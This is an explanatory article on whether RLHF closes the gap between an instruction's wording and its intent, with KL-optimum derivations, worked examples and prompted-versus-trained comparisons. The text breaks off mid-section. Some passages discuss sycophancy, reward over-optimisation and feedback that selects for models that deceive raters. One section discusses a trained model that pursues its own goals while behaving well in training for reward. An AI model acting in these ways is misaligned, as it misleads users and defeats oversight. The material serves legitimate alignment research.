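# Human-feedback training and prompt steering: do learned preferences close the gap between wording and intent?

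## Steering by prompt and steering by training

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The two main ways to steer its behavior are prompting, which means writing something into its input, and further training, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The best-known kind of further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they chose. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and leading developers have used it extensively since.

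The wording of an instruction usually conveys only part of its purpose. For example, a user might paste in a business plan for a coffee subscription service and ask for a frank critique. The plan's revenue forecast assumes that no subscriber will ever cancel. The user is about to put her savings into the company and wants to know whether that is a mistake, but she doesn't mention this in her request. Preference training might teach a model to infer her purpose. It might also teach the model the separate skill of sounding frank.

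### What a prompt does

Before any of this, the model learns in pretraining to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as the average log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Every token counts equally, whatever its quality or use. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue it with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in text. A base model given the coffee plan and the request for a critique might produce another appendix to the plan.

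A prompt can steer even a base model, because the model's output is a conditional distribution. Given a prompt x, the model produces a response y with probability π(y | x). The weights fix the function π, so changing the prompt changes only x. Adding the line "Notes from an investor who turned this company down" after the plan makes critical sentences much more probable, since text under such a heading tends to be critical. The line doesn't change the network, and removing it removes its effect. Prompt-level steering therefore takes little effort and is easy to undo, but it can only bring out behaviour that the existing weights make likely under some input.

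Assistants get their prompts in a more organised form. Software sorts the conversation into roles, conventionally "system", "user" and "assistant", and a chat template joins everything into one sequence of tokens with special markers between the parts. The system prompt comes first. The developer or operator writes it, and the user normally does not see it. It may contain today's date, a correction for a bad habit, or an instruction about manner (Lambert's example is a chatbot that must always talk like a pirate). The system prompt is part of the network's input x, like the rest of the text, but it has a special role because later training uses conversations in the same format. Lambert adds that OpenAI and other providers now place further instructions above the system message, which they may or may not disclose. The coffee entrepreneur's request could therefore come after two layers of instructions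 that she has never read.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual route from base model to assistant starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on good responses, written or collected for a range of prompts, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards the loss. For the business plan, the model would need an example of a good critique and would learn to reproduce it word by word. Lambert contrasts this per-token update with RLHF, which adjusts the model according to a judgement of the whole response and shows it what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

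RLHF then proceeds in three steps, beginning with collecting comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and counted all the remaining comparisons equally. The comparisons used in training therefore showed which response a rater preferred, but not why or by how much.

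The second step fits a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The standard way to connect such scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, according to which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons. Because only the differences between scores matter, adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no predictions. The score therefore has no zero that marks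 an acceptable answer. A high score for a critique predicts that raters will prefer it to the alternatives, which may all be poor.

In the third step the reward model takes over from the raters. The language model, starting from its SFT version π₀, generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the weights towards what scored well. The aim is to find the model π that maximises

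E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new model produces, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain what the penalty is for: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and without some restraint the language model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

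The number β sets the optimisation pressure. Suppose the starting model writes a certain style of critique once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores that style two points above everything else. Always using that style gives a divergence of ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats, from the starting model. With β = 1 the penalty is 6.9 points, which outweighs the gain of two. With β = 10 the penalty is 0.69 points, and the complete switch is worthwhile. (The exact optimum shifts probability gradually, multiplying each response's starting probability by a factor exponential in β times its reward.) The penalty can be very weak in practice. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to β = 1,000. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than a tenth of a point off the reward, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary. In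 such a run, the length of training presumably did more than the penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so we cannot tell from β alone how hard a given model was pushed.

Papers define β in two opposite ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) puts 1/β in front of the penalty, as in the formula above, so a larger β means a weaker tie to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues, like Lambert, put β itself in front of the penalty, so a larger β means a stronger tie. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) follows this second convention and divides the reward by β where the first convention multiplies. A β of 0.1 in these works is a β of 10 in the formula above, and a reader who misses the difference will get statements about optimisation pressure backwards.

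Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective with a simpler procedure. Any reward has a best model under the objective, and the reward can be written in terms of that model. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). The leftover term would take a great deal of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. Training then reduces to a classification problem on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the language model during training. The reward is still implicit in the ratio of the two probabilities, and any flaws in the comparisons carry over to the trained model.

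Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the language model. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Like β, N controls how strongly the output is optimized for reward. With a larger N, the selected response tends to score higher on the reward model's scale.

Current recipes contain much more than this. Lambert's canonical early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000. By 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training. A large and growing share of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code passes its tests. No such program exists for a frank critique of a coffee company, so the training signal for requests like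 that still has to come from a person's judgement or a model of it.

### Token-level and goal-level behaviour

Here, token-level behaviour means what a reader can see in a model's words: phrasing, format, tone and apparent obedience. Goal-level behaviour means whether the whole response serves the objective behind the instruction, including in cases its writer did not foresee. Neither is a standard measurement, and no common benchmark reports them. Researchers who write "token-level" usually mean that a training method assigns credit to each token separately.

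For the coffee plan, token-level evidence of success would be blunt sentences, a heading such as "Serious problems" and no praise. Goal-level success would be the user understanding that the forecast ignores cancellations. The two often occur together, but a response could harshly criticize the company name as forgettable, the slogan as weak and the logo as amateurish, and never mention the forecast. This is surface compliance, output that looks as if it follows the instruction but misses its objective. Conversely, a kindly worded reply that opens with the cancellation problem and works out its effect on revenue would look insufficiently frank but be far more useful.

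Whether a training method scores single tokens or whole responses does not determine what the score measures. A reward for a complete response can still depend only on its tone, if tone decided the raters' choices. The mathematics therefore does not support the claim that SFT teaches wording because it works token by token, while RLHF teaches goals because it judges the whole response.

To measure the gap, a study needs both a surface score, such as a reward model's output or a reader's impression of how well the response followed the instructions, and a measure of the objective that does not depend on that score. For the business plan, researchers can easily do this by planting a known flaw in the forecast, having one group of readers rate the responses for frankness, and separately recording whether each response identifies the flaw. If training raises the ratings but leaves the detection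 rate unchanged, the model has become better at sounding frank.

Shapira and colleagues build the same separation into their theory of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They define sycophancy by a statistic for whether a response endorses the false belief, and keep that statistic separate from the reward so that they can study how it changes as β rises. Bai and colleagues had people compare successive snapshots of a model in training, then checked the results against the improvement the reward model predicted. Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, they also split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the language model against one and evaluated it with the other. They note that this test is inconclusive because two reward models built from the same raters' choices may share the same mistakes. The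 independence of the second measure matters in nearly every experiment of this type.

### Where wording and intent can part

A gap can arise at five points in the pipeline: the raters' judgements, the reward model, the optimisation, generalisation to new cases, and the response to later instructions.

Raters can make mistakes, or judge well by a standard other than the intended one. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 examples, where chance would give 50%. They had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, a falsehood that is easy to check. An error in a revenue forecast would take more effort to find, and a rater, who has no savings at stake, has less reason than the user to look for it.

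The reward model can make mistakes that the raters would not. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent, cited a government website and gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly favoured the second. Researchers had written that answer by hand, though, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Across the full set of such test questions, it picked the better answer 86% of the time, against a reported human average of 75%. In each of its few confident errors, it preferred a well-written but subtly misleading answer to an honest but unhelpful one.

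If the raters or the reward model favour the wrong thing, the reward is mis-specified before the language model starts training on it. Optimisation can cause a separate problem. A reward model may be right about nearly all the responses that the starting model produces but wrong about a few unusual ones, and training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are right. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward (the reward model's score) keeps rising while the true reward (what the designers want) stalls or falls. Weaker optimisation helps with over-optimisation, but if the reward is mis-specified, it only means less progress towards the wrong target.

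Nobody can collect comparisons for every request, so a model has to generalise from the ones it was trained on. A model that learned from critiques of essays and code may carry over to business plans the habit of looking for the decisive flaw, or merely the habit of listing three criticisms. Only testing on material left out of training can show which. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) run such tests in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using questions on cultural values from seven areas of everyday life. They reserve two areas, work and family, for testing, and they train on multiple-choice questions but also test free-text answers.

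The last place is in later use, when someone asks the trained model for something else. Suppose training has made balanced, encouraging feedback the model's default behaviour, what it does when the prompt gives no direction. This may be exactly what the developers wanted. But if a user writes "no encouragement, only the reasons this could fail" and still gets encouragement, the model has lost some steerability, the capacity to adopt a specified behaviour on request. Dierking and colleagues stress that a test of default behaviour cannot distinguish a model that tends to respond in one way from one that can no longer respond in any other. They therefore test three things separately: what the model chooses under a neutral prompt, what it chooses when the prompt tells it to follow a stated principle, and whether it can pick out which of two responses fits that principle. In their terms, a model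 that passes the recognition test but fails the steering test "won't" comply, and one that fails both "can't". Loss of steerability is distinct from mis-specification and over-optimisation, although the same training run could produce all three.

### Whose intent

Whether a reply counts as a goal-level failure depends on whose goal the test was meant to capture. Suppose the coffee entrepreneur reaches the model through a bank's app for small businesses, and the bank has used its system prompt to tell the model to keep customers encouraged. The user wants to hear that her forecast is wrong. The bank, as the operator, wants her to stay cheerful and keep using the app. The developer that trained the model may also have rules, for example that operators may not use the model to mislead users about something that could cost them money. A warm reply that doesn't mention cancellations until its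 fourth paragraph would probably satisfy the bank and perhaps the developer, but it would serve the user badly.

The raters complicate this further, because the comparisons record their preferences, and they are usually none of the three. Bai and colleagues' 63% is a rough measure of the difference between one group of developers and the people who supplied their training signal. A study of the gap between wording and intent therefore has to state whose objective it measures, and studies differ. Bai and colleagues' comparisons of snapshots use crowdworkers' preferences as the standard. Shapira and colleagues use factual accuracy, whatever the user would like to hear. Dierking and colleagues use the principle stated in the prompt, even where it conflicts with what the model would otherwise recommend. The same model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

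## What theory predicts when a prompt and a learned reward disagree

Suppose the coffee entrepreneur asks for a blunt critique, but the reward model used to train her assistant scores encouraging replies higher. If training exactly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, a short formula gives the probability that the assistant will do as she asks. Real training doesn't meet this condition exactly, but researchers who disagree about how RLHF compares with prompting often base their arguments on the formula.

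### The optimum

Objectives of this kind split into a separate problem for each prompt, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, so we can fix one prompt x and ignore the rest. To find the best model for that prompt, define a new distribution

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward and putting the result back into the objective turns the objective into

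(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique optimum is therefore π*, the starting model's distribution with each response reweighted by exp(β × reward). A response with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability under π*, so training can only redistribute probability among responses the starting model could already produce.

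Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B removes Z(x):

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(β · (r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

The prompt affects the odds before training, because the starting model's output also depends on it. Training then multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on the reward. The same equation holds for two groups of responses, such as blunt and encouraging critiques, if every response in a group has the same reward.

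### Two kinds of conditioning

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given evidence. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(β × reward) serves as the evidence, though the paper uses the opposite convention for β. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is exactly the distribution of the starting model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. Setting β = 2 in effect counts the same evidence twice.

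With a reward model fitted by the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds.

Korbak and colleagues stress that without the KL penalty, the model would collapse onto the highest-scoring response, no matter how well the reward captured human preferences. They conclude that the method succeeds because of this penalty, which turns reward maximisation into an approximation of a Bayesian update.

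*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also treats a pre-trained model as a predictor of text, and a prompt as a way to condition it on certain words having appeared. A reward can impose a condition that would be hard to write as a prompt, such as that raters would like the text.

On this view, prompting and RLHF are two of the ways to condition the same predictor. Korbak (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024) also tried conditioning during pretraining, by training models to imitate internet text together with scores for how well it matched human preferences. He found using feedback from the start tended to work better than using it only in supervised fine-tuning.

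### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. When the entrepreneur asks for bluntness, the starting model writes a blunt critique with probability 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The reward model scores every encouraging critique one point higher than every blunt one, regardless of the prompt. At β = 1, the odds of a blunt critique fall to 9 × e^(−1), or about 3.3 to 1. The table compares this reward with one that scores both kinds of critique equally and one that adds a point for whichever kind the entrepreneur requests.

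| β | Reward favours encouragement regardless of the prompt | Reward is indifferent | Reward favours what the prompt requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 55% | 90% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 90% | 99.8% |

Each entry is the probability of a blunt critique after a request for one. In the first column, encouragement becomes the likelier response once β exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. A one-point difference in reward reflects only a 73% majority among raters, but at β = 4 it is enough to make encouragement likelier despite a fairly effective instruction.

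The result therefore depends on whether the reward responds to the prompt. More optimisation makes the model follow the prompt less in the first column and more in the last. The mathematics of RLHF doesn't make either case more likely. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score blunt responses highly when the prompt asks for bluntness, but only if raters chose blunt responses to such prompts.

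Real rewards probably mix the two. Suppose following the instruction adds half a point and being encouraging adds a whole point. Complying with a request for encouragement then scores 1.5 points more than not complying, while complying with a request for bluntness scores 0.5 points less. At β = 2, compliance with the first request rises from 90% to 99.4%, and compliance with the second falls from 90% to 77%. A test that averaged both requests would show only a small drop, from 90% to 88%, and hide the rise in one and the larger fall in the other.

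Even a reward that favours following the instruction may reflect only its wording. Suppose a quarter of the starting model's blunt critiques mention that the revenue forecast ignores cancellations. If the reward model scores these no higher than the other blunt critiques, their share stays at a quarter for any β. Training can then raise the rate of blunt replies to 99.8% without making a blunt reply any more likely to contain what the entrepreneur needs. If the reward model instead gave three extra points for finding the flaw, β = 2 would raise the share from 25% to about 99%. Under the formula, preference training can therefore close the gap between wording and intent, provided that the reward model scores replies that meet the intent above those that match only the wording.

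The example also shows how a change in default behaviour differs from a loss of steerability. Suppose the starting model is blunt half the time under a neutral prompt. With the reward that always favours encouragement, β = 2 lowers this to 12%, while the explicit request for bluntness still gets a blunt reply 55% of the time. The request multiplies the odds of bluntness by nine both before and after training. If this multiplier shrinks in an experiment, as one might expect where Dierking and colleagues report a loss of steerability, a shift in the default cannot fully explain the result. Either the reward penalised bluntness more when the prompt requested it, or training did not reach a separate optimum for each prompt.

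A user can compensate for a contrary reward with a stronger prompt. To get back to 90% at β = 4, she would need wording that gave the starting model odds of about 490 to 1. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves under certain assumptions that context can still bring out behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

### Is the trained model still a predictor?

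Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned in a particular way, rather than some kind of agent. They consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can reason about a trained model much as they would about a prompted one, by asking what sort of text it is predicting.

Human-feedback training might still select the wrong condition. A reward for helpfulness could select for text by a very helpful AI or by an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would score well in training. In the coffee example, the condition could be "a critique by someone who wants to protect her savings" or "a critique by someone who wants to look frank". Raters who do not check the forecast would give both similar scores. We cannot use the Bayesian reading to tell which condition training has selected, because it concerns the probabilities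 of responses, and the two conditions can produce the same responses on the training prompts.

The more worrying possibility is that RLHF produces a model with goals of its own, which behaves well in training because this gets it a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. In the first, the order in which a model learns things matters a lot. A pre-trained model has to predict people who plan and pursue goals, so it presumably contains some machinery for planning. RLHF might at first make the model predict a helpful person, then strip away everything except the planning machinery, which would then choose the model's outputs directly.

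The second route assumes that training tends to find the simplest model that scores well, whatever the order of learning. RLHF has to store its condition in the weights, whereas a prompt's condition is already in the input. An accurate description of "helpful" might be very complicated, so an agent with a simple goal could take less space in the weights if it worked out for itself what the raters wanted and did it for as long as training lasted.

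A new prompt makes a predictor predict something else, while an agent might treat the same prompt as information about what its overseers want to see and continue to pursue its goal. Hubinger and colleagues think the conditioning hypothesis is more likely to hold if the order of learning matters, because RLHF starts from a model that is probably a predictor. They suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, to keep the model a predictor.

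They also write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, RLHF with a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. This seems too strong, because the formula fixes how probable each response is under a given prompt, and a predictor and an agent could match those probabilities on every training prompt but differ on other prompts. But both routes to an agent are conjectures about what training finds easiest, and the formula is not evidence for them either.

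The persona selection model, which Anthropic set out in 2026, is a more recent version of the conditioning view. According to this account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant users talk to is one of them. Preference training would then largely determine which character appears by default. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that the account leaves open how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

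### Is RLHF worse than prompting?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, argued that other ways of getting useful work out of a model, such as writing a careful prompt or generating 100 outputs and having another model choose the best, have no clear advantage over RLHF. He was not defending RLHF with unaided human raters as a safety plan. He wrote that if raters are wrong about which actions are good, their feedback selects for models that deceive them.

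A commenter called davidad argued that RLHF, unlike the alternatives, damages the link between signs of quality and real quality. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned are to some extent better reasoned, and a pre-trained model reproduces that link. Filtering its outputs for answers that look well reasoned should therefore also select some that are. But raters reward the signs, so in his view reinforcement learning can find ways to produce them without the quality.

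Shlegeris accepted that human feedback has systematic errors but doubted the contrast with filtering. RLHF with a KL penalty multiplies the starting distribution by exp(β × reward), which he argued does not generally break the connection any more than picking the best of N outputs does. A simple example supports him. Suppose the persuasiveness and truth of the starting model's answers, each measured in standard deviations from its average, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Reweighting by persuasiveness with β = 2 raises average persuasiveness by two standard deviations and average truth by one. Selecting only answers that are two standard deviations more persuasive than average also raises average truth by one.

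Sam Marks, another commenter, built a toy model in which RLHF does do worse. The model's output is a weighted sum of three processes. One optimizes for both truth and persuasiveness, one only for truth, and one only for persuasiveness. Training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the weights, which must add up to one. If the third process is on average slightly more persuasive than the first (for example, 1.1 against 1.0), training gives it all the weight, and the truth score drops to zero. Filtering the original model's outputs for persuasiveness would have raised that score.

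Paul Christiano, a co-author of early RLHF research, replied that this model cannot produce the distribution that filtering gives. He argued that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only from a limitation of this kind. Marks had already noticed that his model could not represent the formula's optimum either, but he doubted that a real network could represent it well. He also doubted that his example explained the failures researchers see in RLHF, because best-of-N sampling produces similar ones.

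The argument for a special harm from RLHF therefore depends on how close real training comes to the optimum. It is weak at the optimum, but davidad's objection holds if training instead changes whichever internal process most easily raises the score. Erik Jenner, who made a similar point in the thread, said he was unsure what kinds of changes RLHF makes in practice. He added that sufficiently strong filtering can also break the connection, for example if the most convincing answers tend to be simple and false.

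Shlegeris also argued that RLHF is probably safer than prompting, because it gets more useful performance out of a model, so developers could reach a given level of usefulness with a less capable one. Rohin Shah gave a proof that depends on two conditions. If RLHF increases a model's useful performance more than prompting does, and increases its capacity for harm by the same amount as prompting, then it is at least as likely to make the model useful enough without making it dangerous. Shah added that the proof no longer holds when those amounts are uncertain. The argument also assumes the point in dispute, since davidad's complaint was that RLHF adds a harm that other methods avoid.

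### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula gives every prompt its own optimum, but a language model has a single set of weights for all of them. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes the objective used in practice as an average over a finite list of training prompts. An update that makes the model more encouraging on many neutral requests may also make it more encouraging when someone asks for bluntness, even if the reward favours bluntness there. Shared weights can also help, as when a model that learned to follow instructions about essays also follows them about business plans. The KL penalty applies only to the prompts on the list, so it does not directly limit how much the model changes on other prompts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the model may be unable to reproduce the optimum exactly with any setting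 of its weights.

Training may also stop well before it converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser for this objective, and lists sampling, credit assignment and variance control among the factors that can affect the result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for verifiable rewards, but notes that many algorithms in use maximise approximations of the objective.

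The discrepancy can be large, as in the runs by Bai and colleagues, which used a β of 1,000. At the optimum for that value, an instruction with odds of 9 to 1 could offset a reward gap of only about 0.002 points, so the prompt would have almost no effect wherever the reward opposed it. Their models were still usable assistants, so training in such a run never came near the optimum that the formula describes.

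A smaller value of β might describe a partly trained model better. Korbak and colleagues mention that the average reward in those runs rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which their theory does not yet explain. The formula produces this pattern if the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve. With standard deviation σ, reweighting adds βσ² to the average reward at a divergence of β²σ²/2 nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This would fit a model that passes near the optimum for each small β before reaching larger ones, although other paths could produce the same curve. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the Bayesian result holds exactly when developers limit divergence by stopping early, but suspect that the difference from an explicit penalty matters little in practice.

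The last assumption is that the reward is correct. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from trying to reach it. Better optimisation helps only with the second, so if the reward is wrong, a better algorithm would reproduce its mistakes more faithfully. Small mistakes can add up if they consistently favour one kind of response, which is how Shapira and colleagues explain sycophancy.

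A single large mistake can do as much damage. LawrenceC, another participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one freak sentence to which the reward model mistakenly gives 100,000. Suppose all are equally likely at first. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000, so the freak sentence turns up about once in 10,000 draws. Under the formula, it makes up half of all outputs once β reaches about 0.00014. At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the model has learned almost nothing about quality by the time the error accounts for half its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded reward, which would prevent this. With a cap of 100, the freak sentence would have no more influence than the best ordinary one.

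## Prompted models compared with preference-trained models

In the formula for the optimum, a prompt and a learned reward both multiply the odds of a response, so a good enough prompt could in principle have the same effect as training. Researchers have compared the two directly since the early 2020s. Their results depend heavily on how much effort went into the prompt and on what they measured. Often they measured a person's impression of the output.

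### Training a prompt into the weights

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested how far a prompt alone could make a language model "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH). The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it before any of the tests existed and did not try to optimise it. The team tried it on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (weights).

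Larger models gained more from the prompt. The researchers wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and recorded which answer the question made relatively more probable under the model. The prompt raised scores even on harmful requests, although none of its 14 conversations showed an assistant refusing one. This is some evidence of goal-level behaviour, since the models extended the pattern to cases not in the prompt. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text, and the prompt reversed that trend. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions but improved the two largest.

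The models scored highest on honesty when choosing the better of two written answers, which is easier than producing one, but they made things up in open conversation. Askell and colleagues worried that prompting might only teach a model to imitate honest-sounding people, so that it might, for example, falsely imply that it could book a flight.

A long prompt uses up space and computation every time the model runs, so they also developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. If C is the prompt and p₀ the original model, training looks for a new model p that minimises

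KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)),

where X is drawn from a large body of ordinary text. The new model, without the prompt, then predicts what the old one predicted with it. Simply fine-tuning on the text of the prompt has a different effect. A model that sees the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list has learned that such lists are common, but it does not expect a new text to begin with 64.

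The distilled models were about as good as the prompted ones at avoiding toxic text. When contractors chatted with both and picked the more helpful and honest response, they chose the prompted model about 53% of the time. Distillation almost completely replaced a very long prompt, but it trained models to match the prompted model's behaviour and used no human preferences.

Those contractors made about 6,000 comparisons between models. Their ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely rose between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, the ratings had stopped tracking quality above 13 billion parameters before anyone trained a model on them.

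The same researchers trained preference models, also called reward models, and compared them with models that had only learned to imitate good answers. The preference models were much better at judging work with many grades of quality, such as summaries. On pass-or-fail questions, such as whether code passes its tests, the two performed about equally. These results made human comparisons look promising as a training signal, but the researchers did not use them to train an assistant in that study.

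### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

OpenAI made that comparison a few months later in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team used SFT and RLHF to turn GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. Paid raters then compared the two models' responses to requests from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. The raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in front of each request to get it to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, with or without the examples.

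On the Bradley-Terry scale, a preference of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points and one of 71% to a lead of about 0.9, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap. Two of the researchers each spent only an hour looking for their two best candidates, and the final prompt was the one whose outputs scored highest on the reward model. A longer search might have closed more of the gap. But selecting by reward model also gave the prompt a little of the same optimisation that InstructGPT received.

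The requests may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. So Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, with similar results. Raters who had not contributed to the training data agreed with the original group, so InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of a few people.

These raters could check only some aspects of a response. They gave each response a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction and kept to explicit constraints like "two paragraphs or less". They had to infer what the customer wanted from the request alone and did not know what the response was for. At first they also marked whether a response was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how customers would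 use the text. They could tell that a critique of the coffee plan was blunt without checking the forecast.

One of the yes-or-no questions comes closer to measuring the objective. For tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only what is in the source, raters marked whether the model had invented anything. InstructGPT invented something in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. A summary is useful only if it is faithful, and a rater can check this against the source, so training improved the content of these responses as well as their manner.

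Other results suggest that preference training changed the model's manner. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging instead. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that the model's answers could sound careful and still miss an obviously false premise.

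Training let InstructGPT follow instructions without the introductory examples used to prompt GPT-3, but an operator who wanted respectful text still had to ask for it. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, about equally toxic when the prompt asked for nothing, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxicity. As in the earlier worked example with a reward for following the request, training made the model obey more reliably.

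Fine-tuning alone does not explain InstructGPT's lead over prompted GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, and raters judged the resulting models about as good as GPT-3 prompted with worked examples. The collections were mostly tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted brainstorming and open-ended writing.

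### Which tokens change

If a prompt can achieve half of what RLHF does, perhaps training mostly brings out what the base model can already do. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Their evidence was LIMA, a model that became a good assistant after supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

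In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared tuned models with their base models token by token. The tuned model first answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

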